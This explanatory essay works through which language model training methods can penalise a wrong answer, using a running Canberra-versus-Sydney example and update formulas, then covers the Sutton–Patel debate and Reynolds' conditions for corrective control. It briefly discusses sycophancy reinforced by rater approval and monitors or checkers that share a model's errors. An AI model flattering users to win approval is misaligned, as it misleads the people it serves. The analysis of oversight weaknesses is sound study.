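# Training data that shapes a language model and feedback that can tell it it is wrong

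## How a language model is trained, and the two roles a training input can play

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It takes in some text, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of its neural network act on one another. Training changes these weights. What the model gets right or wrong about the world depends on how training has set them, because nobody types facts into it directly.

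Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Training could affect this mistake in two ways. The developer could train the model on more text about Australia, which would shift the odds of "Sydney" and "Canberra" no matter what the model would have answered. Or the developer could let the model answer, have someone or something judge the answer, and change the weights to make "Sydney" less likely because it was wrong. Modern training uses both methods, usually at different stages, and you can't always tell from a stage's name which one it uses.

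### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models going through billions or trillions of examples, in runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers gather the text, much of it from the web, and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. A training program then goes through the text token by token. Each time, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

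Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this self-supervised learning because the next word of the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to add labels. They also point out that when the program moves on to the next word, it ignores the model's prediction and continues from the actual text. If the model favoured "Sydney" and the text has "Canberra", the model makes its next prediction from the text with "Canberra".

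Training on a web page with the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes "Canberra" more probable after "The capital of Australia is". Probabilities must add up to one, so the combined probability of the other candidates falls. A page with "Sydney" in the same place makes "Sydney" more probable and "Canberra" less so, through the same mechanism. Nobody has judged either sentence or asked the model anything.

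The result is a base model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones. It also may not answer a question it is given. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy.

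Supervised fine-tuning gets the model to answer. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model on them with the same next-token procedure. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT and about a million, most of them machine-written, for Tülu 3, a more recent open recipe. If one example pairs the question about Australia with "Canberra", the weights shift towards "Canberra". Somebody judged that answer to be good, but they did so before the model was involved, and their judgement didn't depend on what the model would have written.

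The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, which reverses the order. The model first produces an output, which is then scored with a number called the reward. Training makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning a way of choosing outputs.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters see a prompt with two or more answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and developers use the scores to update the main model's weights. They usually add a penalty to keep the main model from moving too far from its starting point.

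The raters supply a comparison. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. If a rater has to choose between "Sydney, Australia's famous harbour city" and "I think maybe Sydney?" as answers to a question about Australia's capital, the reward model will learn something from the choice, but not that the capital is Canberra.

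Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this arrangement but replaces the rater with a language model. This makes judgements inexpensive, but the judge may have no more information than the model it is judging. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes such rewards as a second look at the same information, through which the judge's own biases can pass into the trained model. If the judge has learned from its own training data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will score "Sydney" highly, and having it mark more answers will not remove an error that both models share.

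For some tasks, a program can judge the model's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), this program, called the verifier, compares a mathematical answer with a known solution or runs generated code against a set of tests. For the Australian question, a one-line answer key is enough. "Canberra" gets a reward of one and "Sydney" gets zero.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm in which the model answers each question several times and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers are "Sydney" and two are "Canberra", then "Sydney" becomes less probable and "Canberra" more probable. If all eight are "Sydney", every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that, in general, reinforcement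 learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes.

In self-play, the model also supplies the tasks. One copy may set problems for another to solve, or two copies may play a game against each other. Some methods use a grounded reward, which depends on something outside the model, such as the rules of the game or the result of running code the model wrote. Others use an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the model's outputs alone. A common version rewards the answer that most of the samples give. If six samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and two name Canberra, that rule penalises the two correct answers.

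Developers mix these stages and repeat them. The early recipe was fine-tuning, then training a reward model, then RLHF. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through a short round of fine-tuning, then a long run of RLVR, then more fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then a last round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with reward models. Work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training, according to *What Broke &amp; Why*. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models, then merge their skills into a single model.

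### Influence, rejection and the target

Every training input in these stages influences the model. Influence here means any effect on the weights, whether or not the input is true and whatever the model would have said. False web pages, encyclopedia articles, raters' clicks and failed tests all have influence.

A rejection signal is feedback on the model's own output that can be negative because the output is wrong, and that changes the model's weights. Every rejection signal therefore influences the model, but most of the influence comes from other training inputs.

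An output can be wrong only relative to some standard, which we call the target. The target may be the truth, a passing test, a rater's approval or agreement with the model's other answers. A signal can reject an output only for missing that signal's target. Much confusion about whether a model "gets corrected" in training comes from not specifying the target.

Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, even though it contains no rejection signal in this sense, so the distinction doesn't rank the two roles by power. A model trained on enough accurate geography will name Canberra as Australia's capital even if no one has ever marked its answers. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between fitting a fixed body of data and learning from interaction. That distinction is useful, but interaction alone doesn't determine whether a model can be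 corrected on a particular point, because a judge can evaluate many of the model's answers without any verdict depending on which city is the capital.

### A test in three questions

To find out which role a training input plays, one can ask:

1. Does the model's own output enter?
2. Could the verdict have been negative because that output was wrong, and wrong against which target?
3. Does the verdict change the weights?

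If all three answers are yes, the input is a rejection signal for the target named in the second answer. If any answer is no, the input may still influence the model, but it can't serve as a rejection signal.

The first question rules out some data that looks like feedback, including some preference data. Variants of RLHF that need less compute train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and the pairs don't have to come from the model being trained. Lambert mentions popular datasets that pool answers from many models, and reports that data from the model itself, or from closely related models, works better. If a pooled dataset contains a rejected "Sydney", it records another model's mistake. Training on it may well help, but nobody has judged what the model being trained would say.

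The second question is whether the verdict is negative because the answer is wrong. A judge that penalizes long answers may give a low score to a rambling paragraph that ends in the wrong answer, "Sydney", only because of its length. A simple check is to imagine the same paragraph with "Canberra" at the end. If the score would stay the same, the judge is not rejecting the error. A judge can be imperfect and still pass, because a verdict that depends on correctness only some of the time still carries some information about it. How much it carries depends on the judge's error rates.

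Many verdicts on a model's output never change its weights. For example, a deployed system may use a filter to block a bad answer before the user sees it. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) count both weight updates and corrections made while a model runs as feedback, but only the updates change the weights. A model behind a filter remains as likely as before to produce the blocked answer. Similarly, companies use some thumbs-down clicks for training and others only to compare one model with another. Clicks used only for comparison leave the model that received them unchanged.

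Four inputs that all bear on the Australian question come out as follows.

| Training input | Own output enters? | Could "Sydney" get a negative verdict for being wrong? | Verdict changes the weights? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with "Sydney" | No | There is no verdict | The page changes them, with no verdict involved | Influence only |
| Web page with "Canberra" | No | There is no verdict | The page changes them, with no verdict involved | Influence only |
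| Rater in RLHF who likes confident answers | Yes | Not against the truth; an answer can fail for sounding unsure | Yes, through the reward model | Rejection signal for approval |
| Checker with an answer key | Yes | Yes, against the key | Yes, if the model's sampled answers differ | Rejection signal for matching the key |

The two web pages play the same role in training, although one is true and the other false. The true page pushes the model toward the correct answer, but it would have pushed just as readily if the model had already been answering "Canberra". If the page had been false, nothing in the training procedure would have detected the error. Whether text like this helps depends on what people wrote on the web and what the developer chose to keep.

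Feedback from a rater is the harder case. The rater judges the model's own words, and the judgment can be negative. For example, the rater may prefer a confident "Sydney" to a hesitant one. But the rater may also prefer the confident "Sydney" to "Canberra, I believe, though do check", and then training makes the wrong answer more probable. The system is working as designed to win the rater's approval, but it gets no signal that rejects "Sydney" for being false unless the rater knows Australia's capital or looks it up, and judges the answers on that basis.

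Somebody also wrote the target in the answer key. Flattery is unlikely to affect the verdict of a program that checks answers against the key, but the program applies whatever standard its makers gave it. If the key lists "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the program will reject the correct answer, "Canberra", every time.

### Why the difference matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It relies heavily on training, and so on the hope that training will remove the flaws people care about. But if no training signal can penalize a flaw, the flaw can disappear only by luck or because someone outside the training loop intervenes.

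In the example, luck could correct the model if "Canberra" followed the phrase more often than "Sydney" did on the web, or if training on another subject happened to improve the model's geography. Correction from outside is more dependable. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers alternate between training and testing before release, then collect reports from users and fix the problems they find, often with more fine-tuning. Someone notices that "Sydney" is wrong and adds correct examples to the data or a question to the answer key. The correction depends on that person's knowledge and attention, because the same training procedure could otherwise have continued without removing the error.

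This is a small worry with capital cities, because almost anyone can look one up. It is a bigger worry when the judges share or enjoy the flaw. Lambert gives the example of sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Raters tend to like it, so training for their approval can strengthen the habit while every measure inside the training run improves. Outside help is also harder to find for more difficult work. Yang and colleagues point out that once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people checking the answers may themselves need a model's help to find the errors. If that model makes the same mistakes, the person is much less useful as an outside check.

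## What the update rules show

Each training method has a formula for changing the model's weights. The formula shows whether the change uses anything the model wrote, and what determines whether an answer becomes more or less probable.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to continue "The capital of Australia is". It gives Canberra a probability of 0.30, Sydney 0.60 and Melbourne 0.10. To get these probabilities, the network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all three exponentials. Training changes the weights so that some logits rise and others fall. A real network uses the same weights for many other prompts, so a push on one answer also affects others. Below, three numbers in brackets give the push on the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, in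 that order.

### Next-token prediction

Training reduces a number called the loss. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, writes the loss for next-token prediction, called the cross-entropy loss, as a sum over the text. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual token, given the actual tokens before it. If the text has "Canberra" at this position, the loss there is −log 0.30, or about 1.20. If it has "Sydney", the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51.

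The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each logit rises. For the softmax it has a simple form:

gradient = p − y

Here p is the model's list of probabilities, and y is one for the token in the text and zero for every other token. If the text has "Canberra", the gradient is (−0.70, +0.60, +0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so Canberra's logit rises and the other two fall. If the text has "Sydney", the gradient is (+0.30, −0.40, +0.10), and Sydney's logit rises. One full step on the logits would raise Canberra's probability from 0.30 to 0.59 in the first case, and Sydney's from 0.60 to 0.74 in the second.

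The model's own probabilities, p, affect only the size of each push in this formula. The direction comes from y, which is set by the page, so the update is not feedback on what the model believes. For example, if a model gives Canberra 0.98 and Sydney 0.01, a page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital gives it a push of +0.99 towards Sydney. That is a larger push than the same page would give a model that already favoured Sydney.

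The formula also leaves out whatever the model would have written next, because the model always continues from the text's own words, a practice called teacher forcing. On its own, the model might have continued "Sydney, where Parliament sits on the harbour", but it never writes that sentence during pretraining, so no update can penalize the sentence. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton bases a general objection to next-token prediction on this gap.

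Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, though Patel notes that developers can count it only from the first token of the answer, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

### Scoring an answer the model wrote

In reinforcement learning the model first draws a token from its own probabilities. The oldest of the common methods, REINFORCE, keeps the cross-entropy loss but weights it by the reward minus a baseline. The push on the logits becomes:

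push = (reward − baseline) × (y − p)

Now y is one for the token the model drew. The baseline estimates the model's average reward, and developers often train a second network to supply it. If an answer key gives one point for "Canberra" and none for anything else, this model's average reward is 0.30.

If the model samples "Sydney" and receives a reward of zero, the update is −0.30 × (−0.30, +0.40, −0.10) = (+0.09, −0.12, +0.03). This makes "Sydney" less likely, although nobody supplied the right answer.

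Canberra gains three times as much as Melbourne only because the model already gave it three times the probability. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), who also tried training on failures alone, derive the general rule that a penalty on one token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The penalty contains only the information that "Sydney" is wrong. A model whose second choice was Melbourne would have moved mostly towards Melbourne.

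If a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital replaces the key, "Sydney" earns one point, the average reward is 0.60, and the push is 0.40 × (−0.30, +0.40, −0.10), or (−0.12, +0.16, −0.04). The model wrote the same word and the program applied the same formula, but now "Sydney" becomes more likely.

Averaged over every answer the model might draw, the update from a correct key is (+0.21, −0.18, −0.03). The update from a web page with "Canberra" is (+0.70, −0.60, −0.10). The key's update has exactly the same direction but is 0.30 times as large, which is the model's probability of answering correctly. For a one-word fact, training on a true page therefore has the same effect as training with a correct key, but works faster.

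The gap grows as the model becomes more confident in its error. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.98 to Sydney and 0.01 to each of the other two cities. Rejecting the answer "Sydney" then lowers Sydney's logit by 0.0002, while training on a page containing "Canberra" lowers it by 0.98. Rejection is therefore weakest when the model almost always makes the same mistake. But the page helps only if somebody has already written down the right answer. Perhaps nobody has for a new program or proof, but a test suite can still reject a bad attempt.

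Longer answers are a further difficulty because the reward usually covers the whole answer. If a model writes five accurate sentences about Australia and ends with the wrong answer, "Sydney", a reward of zero lowers the probability of every token, including those in the accurate sentences. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a student model wrongly answers a maths question with 21. The reward makes that attempt less likely but doesn't show where the mistake is, which could be in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. The accurate sentences recover because they also appear in successful answers, but this takes many attempts.

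The update formula also can't show by itself how training will change a model's ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward determines which sampled answers become more or less likely, but the effect on the model's ability also depends on the starting model and the prompt.

### Learning from comparisons

RLHF starts from comparisons, and the usual way to turn them into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then:

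P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the rater's choice. If a rater prefers a confident "Sydney" to a hesitant "Canberra" and the two scores start equal, P is 0.5, and the update pushes Sydney's score up by 0.5 and Canberra's down by 0.5. Once Sydney leads by two points, P is 0.88 and the push shrinks to 0.12.

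The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave it unchanged, so no score on this scale means "wrong". When the reward model later scores the policy's own answers, the calculation is the same as in the example with the mistaken rater, and the probability of "Sydney" rises.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and applies the same preference formula to the policy's own probabilities. Each answer gets β × log(π / π_ref) in place of r, where π is the answer's probability under the current policy, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that limits drift from that model. Training aims to make the chosen answer's value higher than the rejected one's. Lambert stresses that a program can compute the gradient for this exactly,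 without the model generating anything for a judge to score.

When "Canberra" is chosen and "Sydney" is rejected, the push on the logits at the start of training is 0.5β × (+1, −1, 0) for Canberra, Sydney and any other answer. The model's current probabilities cancel out, so a model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 gets the same push as one that gives it 0.001. DPO does lower the logit of a bad answer, but with pooled pairs that answer may be one this model would hardly ever have written.

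*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that in practice training sometimes lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, with the rejected one falling further. The training loss still improves because the gap between them widens, but the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither answer and that nobody has compared with anything.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the method described earlier in which the model answers each question several times. It needs no network to estimate a baseline, because the group provides one. The factor in front of (y − p), called the advantage, is:

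advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are 1, −1, 1, −1. With six answers of "Sydney" and two of "Canberra", each "Canberra" gets an advantage of +1.73 and each "Sydney" gets −0.58. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, that groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier is correct, and that one variant of GRPO filters them out.

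A group of wrong answers can still produce an update if their rewards differ. Suppose a reward model gives a confident "Sydney" 0.8 and a hesitant "Sydney" 0.4. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

Part of the GRPO update does not depend on whether the answer is right. *DeepSeekMath* adds a second term to the advantage, β × (π_ref / π − 1), which pulls each token back towards its probability under a reference model. If the reference model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 and training has lowered it to 0.30, this term is +β and pushes the probability up again. Zhu and colleagues report that developers of reasoning models keep β very small or drop the term. They add that clipping, a common limit on how far one batch can move a probability, does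 not change the direction of the update.

### Discarding failures or pushing them down

A simpler way to use a checker is to have the model write many answers and fine-tune it on the good ones. *STaR* (2022) has the model write out its reasoning along with an answer, keeps the attempts that reach the known correct answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats the cycle.

*STaR* presents the method as an approximate form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. Without a baseline, a failed "Sydney" gives 0 × (−0.30, +0.40, −0.10), so the update is zero. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.30 would have given (+0.09, −0.12, +0.03). Patel lists this among the method's faults under the heading "No Learning from Mistakes", since training reinforces successes but never discourages failures.

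That is right about any single failure but too strong for the whole process. When the model draws "Canberra" and the filter keeps it, Sydney's logit falls by 0.60, because the probabilities have to add up to one. This happens in 30% of draws, so the average push is (+0.21, −0.18, −0.03). REINFORCE with its baseline has exactly the same average, because the pushes that the baseline adds to every draw, successful or not, cancel over many draws.

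So it shouldn't be very surprising that discarding failures works nearly as well. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on successes, was competitive with GRPO and with PPO, the standard algorithm of early RLHF. In their ablations, GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong, not from the way it normalises rewards.

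The match holds only for a single step on many fresh samples. *STaR* takes several steps on the same batch, so training keeps making the kept answers more likely after the model has changed, and the failures that would have balanced them have been discarded. Averages over eight samples per question are also rough.

The filter's rule matters more. *STaR* keeps only attempts that reach the correct answer, so if all eight attempts end in the wrong answer, "Sydney", there is nothing to train on. The recipe Patel describes ranks the attempts and keeps the best, so one of the eight becomes a training example even though it is wrong. Training on it then makes "Sydney" more likely, as training on any other text with "Sydney" in it would.

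### A teacher's score for every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, this is next-token prediction again. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer. The teacher then computes, for each token, the probability it would itself have given that token in the same place. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of a token as:

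advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the training signal is positive where the teacher gives the student's token a higher probability than the student did, and negative where the teacher gives it a lower one. On average over the student's own samples, this pushes the student to match the teacher. It reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text the student writes.

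Many developers now use on-policy distillation. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 as examples of model families trained with such a stage. One attraction is that it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. In figures from Qwen3's developers, republished by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

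If the teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, and the student draws "Sydney", the advantage is log(0.08 / 0.60), or about −2.0, and the push is (+0.60, −0.81, +0.20). This is almost seven times as strong as the push from the answer key's score of zero. If the teacher instead gives Sydney 0.90, the advantage is about +0.41 and the push is (−0.12, +0.16, −0.04), the same to two decimals as from the mistaken rater. If the teacher gives Sydney 0.50, the update slightly lowers the student's probability of Sydney, even if Sydney is also the teacher's most probable answer. The target is the teacher's set of probabilities, so the truth affects the update only to the extent that those probabilities reflect it.

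Scoring each token partly solves the problem of finding the mistake. Shao and colleagues found that the 5% of tokens with the widest gap between teacher and student accounted for 54% of the total push in one trained model. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which can solve the problem, gives low scores to the words that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. It does not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was easy to predict from the arithmetic before it.

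The same could happen with the capital. If a student has already written "The largest city is always the capital, so the capital is", a teacher that would otherwise answer Canberra may still predict "Sydney" next. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, call it a trap when the student makes an early mistake, the teacher's predictions follow from it, and their agreement looks like success. More than 60% of the answers they sampled contained at least one long stretch of close agreement, though agreement on correct reasoning looks the same from token to token. When they cut answers off once agreement persisted, average length fell from 1,480 tokens to 596, and average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.27% to 31.08%. The gain is small, but the student evidently lost little by training without the teacher's scores on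 the 60% of tokens that were cut.

This qualifies Thinking Machines Lab's description of the reverse KL as "unhackable". A low value means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's next words, but it may do so only because they continue an earlier mistake.

A negative score also doesn't guarantee that the student will change much. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students on code and mathematics using seven student–teacher pairings. When the teacher was a copy of the student given extra reinforcement learning, the loss fell by an average of 96.2% over 200 updates. With larger teachers, it fell by only 25.1%, and the students closed between 13% and 47.5% of the accuracy gap. Teacher and student still disagreed when progress stopped. The logged gradients had shrunk early, and the researchers don't claim to know why.

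### The methods side by side

The table sorts the methods by whether the model's own output is judged. "Negative" here means the output can be rated below the target in the last column.

| Method | Own output judged? | Negative verdict possible? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | No | No; the text sets the direction | There is no verdict |
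| Training a reward model | Only if the policy wrote the answers in the pair | Yes, for the losing answer, but the update goes to the reward model | Which answer the rater preferred |
| RLHF and RLAIF, policy update | Yes | Yes, if the score is below the baseline | The reward model's or AI judge's score |
| GRPO with a checker | Yes | Yes, if rewards in the group differ | The answer key or tests |
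| DPO on pooled pairs | No | Yes, for another model's answer | Which answer the rater preferred |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | Yes | Yes, for the losing answer | Which answer the rater preferred |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, but a failure drops out and gives no push of its own | The filter's rule |
| On-policy distillation | Yes, token by token | Yes, if the teacher rates the token lower than the student did | The teacher's probabilities, given what the student has already written |

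## The dispute over whether text can correct a model

During pretraining, the text sets the direction of every update, and no update judges anything the model has written. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, draws a strong conclusion from this: a model trained on text has no knowledge for later training to build on. He argued the point in September 2025 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025). (This is a different Patel from the one whose account of the training formulas appears above.)

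### Sutton's argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth for it to be about and some way of checking it.
2. For actions, a goal supplies the standard. In reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.
3. For predictions, events supply the standard. You predict, and then you see what happens.
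4. A language model has neither standard. It learns from examples of what people said, gets no feedback on whether its own words were right, and doesn't change when something unexpected follows.
5. So there is no right thing for it to say, and what it took from text is not prior knowledge of anything.

Sutton's conclusion challenges the usual defence of pretraining, which Patel put to him. On that view, imitating people lets a model make reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and reinforcement learning then trains it further. Sutton replied that a first attempt can't be a prior if nothing defines success.

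Engineers make a narrower version of the complaint. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that an agent trained on expert demonstrations never sees the results of actions the experts didn't take, which limits its ability to recover from its own errors.

### Patel's replies

Patel asked whether next-token prediction was already what Sutton wanted, since the model makes a prediction and then updates when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say rather than what the world does in response.

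A minute later Sutton described tokens the other way round, saying, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Both descriptions are right, but at different times. The model predicts incoming tokens during pretraining and produces tokens that people act on when it is in use. The claim that there is no ground truth is therefore too strong, because by Sutton's own account of prediction, pretraining has one, which is the next word on the page. If the page wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" is still the right prediction, and the model learns the page's error.

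In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel called imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. The update formulas partly support this, since training on a true page and training with a correct answer key change the model in the same direction on average. But in pretraining the model makes no attempt that could earn a reward.

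Patel grants in the essay that predicting what a human would say is not ground truth. He thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. His evidence is that reinforcement learning has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, and that nobody could have trained them from scratch.

Patel used the same olympiad example in the interview to argue that models now have goals. Sutton partly agreed. He said mathematics is different because it works out the consequences of assumptions, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but the empirical world has to be learned from what happens. He explained the difference further in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). In games and mathematics, people already know the rules that lead from one state to the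 next, and the proof checker Lean applies them, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the friction and wear in a robot's motors.

Running code against tests also means applying known rules, so Sutton's reasoning about mathematics seems to cover programming too. This makes the concession significant, because mathematics and programming are the standard uses of RLVR.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Sutton's hopes for continual learning were reasonable but objected to his terminology. By Mowshowitz's account, Sutton says language models can't do something because they lack some ingredient, and maintains this even when shown models that do it and often have the ingredient too. Patel has a similar complaint about the term "world model", which he thinks Sutton defines by the process needed to build one rather than by what it can do. These objections count against the claim that language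 models aren't intelligent. They matter less for the claim about feedback, because the training run determines whether a judgment of an answer changes the weights, regardless of terminology.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A model that has had a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got feedback on its own words during that run, so the premise that it gets none is false for that part of its training. By Sutton's definition, there is then a right thing to say, which is whatever earns the reward.

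The conclusion about priors also fails, because the argument includes no reason why the standard must exist while the belief is forming. A base model can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 before anyone writes an answer key, and people can still use the key to check that probability afterwards.

But if Sutton's definition of "right" is whatever brings reward, the mistaken rater from the earlier example makes "Sydney" the right answer.

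The premise about consequences still holds in part. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that inside a tool-using loop, next-token prediction can work as a policy for choosing actions, and the results come back as text that affects the next prediction. So the model does get feedback from outside itself. But people build the environments in which models practise and choose the skills to be taught, as Patel admits when he restates Sutton's case. He adds that an episode of tens of thousands of tokens may end in a single reward, which carries far less information than an animal gets from what it observes as it acts.

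The complaint that models stop learning holds up best. Patel sees a model adjusting to surprise when it revises its approach halfway through a maths problem, but its weights stay the same. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that people keep a language model's knowledge correct by doing a lot of post-training and then freezing it. Here he accepts that training can correct a model and objects only that the correction ends. Not every model is frozen, though. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton to build agents that keep learning, agreed that the coding tool Cursor updates the weights of its Tab model using data from many users, and he thought it did the same for its Composer model. He finds the method inefficient because one user can't teach the model something specific without competing with everyone else's data.

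### Corrections that text carries from the past

Sutton treats text as a record of what people said, but much of it also records what they said after someone corrected them. Suppose a draft encyclopedia article named Sydney as Australia's capital, a reader complained, and an editor changed it. A model trained on the published article is more likely to say "Canberra" partly because of that complaint, even though the reader was not responding to the model.

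Brett Reynolds builds a theory on such cases in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). The paper starts from an older debate about whether a language model's words refer to anything. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without seeing what they are about. Bender and Koller conclude that its replies have no connection to the islands, but some philosophers disagree. Reynolds leaves that question open. Even if the model's "Canberra" does refer to Canberra, that doesn't settle whether anything could catch a new mistake about the city.

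Reynolds calls an output answerable to a target to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. The editor's correction gives the model derivative answerability, because the mismatch had its effect in the past and training preserved that effect. Live answerability requires that a mismatch arising now can affect the output. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model with frozen weights and no search tool would still answer "Canberra".

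Training on text does not guarantee even derivative correction. Propagandists also revise their work, but to please an audience or a party. A model trained on enough propaganda inherits those revisions as durably as another model inherits the corrections of scientists who measured something. Both bodies of text have influence in the sense used here, but only the scientists' text contains corrections made by checking claims against the facts.

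A sentence also does not show how it was produced. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated laboratory test, or from a language model that produces it because reports of that type contain such numbers. Reynolds expects text-only systems to be reliable where the written record is dense and stable, and to preserve a field's general patterns better than its details. Typical failures would be invented quotations and author lists, which have the right form but match no actual record.

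### The five conditions for correcting a new error

Reynolds says a system has "corrective control" when it can detect and repair a new mismatch. Here, the system is the model and any records, tools, checkers and reviewers connected to it for the task. Reynolds lists five conditions and illustrates them with a thermometer attached to a monitor that checks for drift. The details below expand on that example.

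1. Target access: changes in the thing that matters have to reach the system. The monitor consults a separate temperature standard, so it has this.
2. Detectability: the system must be able to register a mismatch. The monitor compares the thermometer with the standard and raises an alert when they differ.
3. An independent check: the check must not simply repeat the error. A monitor calibrated against the drifting thermometer would agree with it forever.
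4. Attribution: the mismatch has to be specific enough to guide a response. An alert that this thermometer reads two degrees high is specific enough, and a warning light for the whole building is not.
5. Effective uptake: a detected mismatch must be able to improve the output in time. This is where the example fails, because the staff ignore every alert.

The thermometer keeps reading two degrees high even though the monitor is always right. Reynolds counts the staff as part of the system, so the system has no capacity for uptake. A low repair rate alone would not show this, since a good thermometer seldom needs repair. The conditions also have to hold along one connected path. If one thermometer has an accurate monitor and a different one has an attentive technician, neither gets corrected.

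Independence is the hardest of the five to establish. Reynolds would measure how often the checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong, and how often it interferes when the model is right. Two models from the same developer may share errors, but their shared origin doesn't prove that they do. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as destructive. Anthropic improved the classifier by giving it more information about the code repository. According to Reynolds, nobody measured whether this made the classifier's errors less like those of the coding model.

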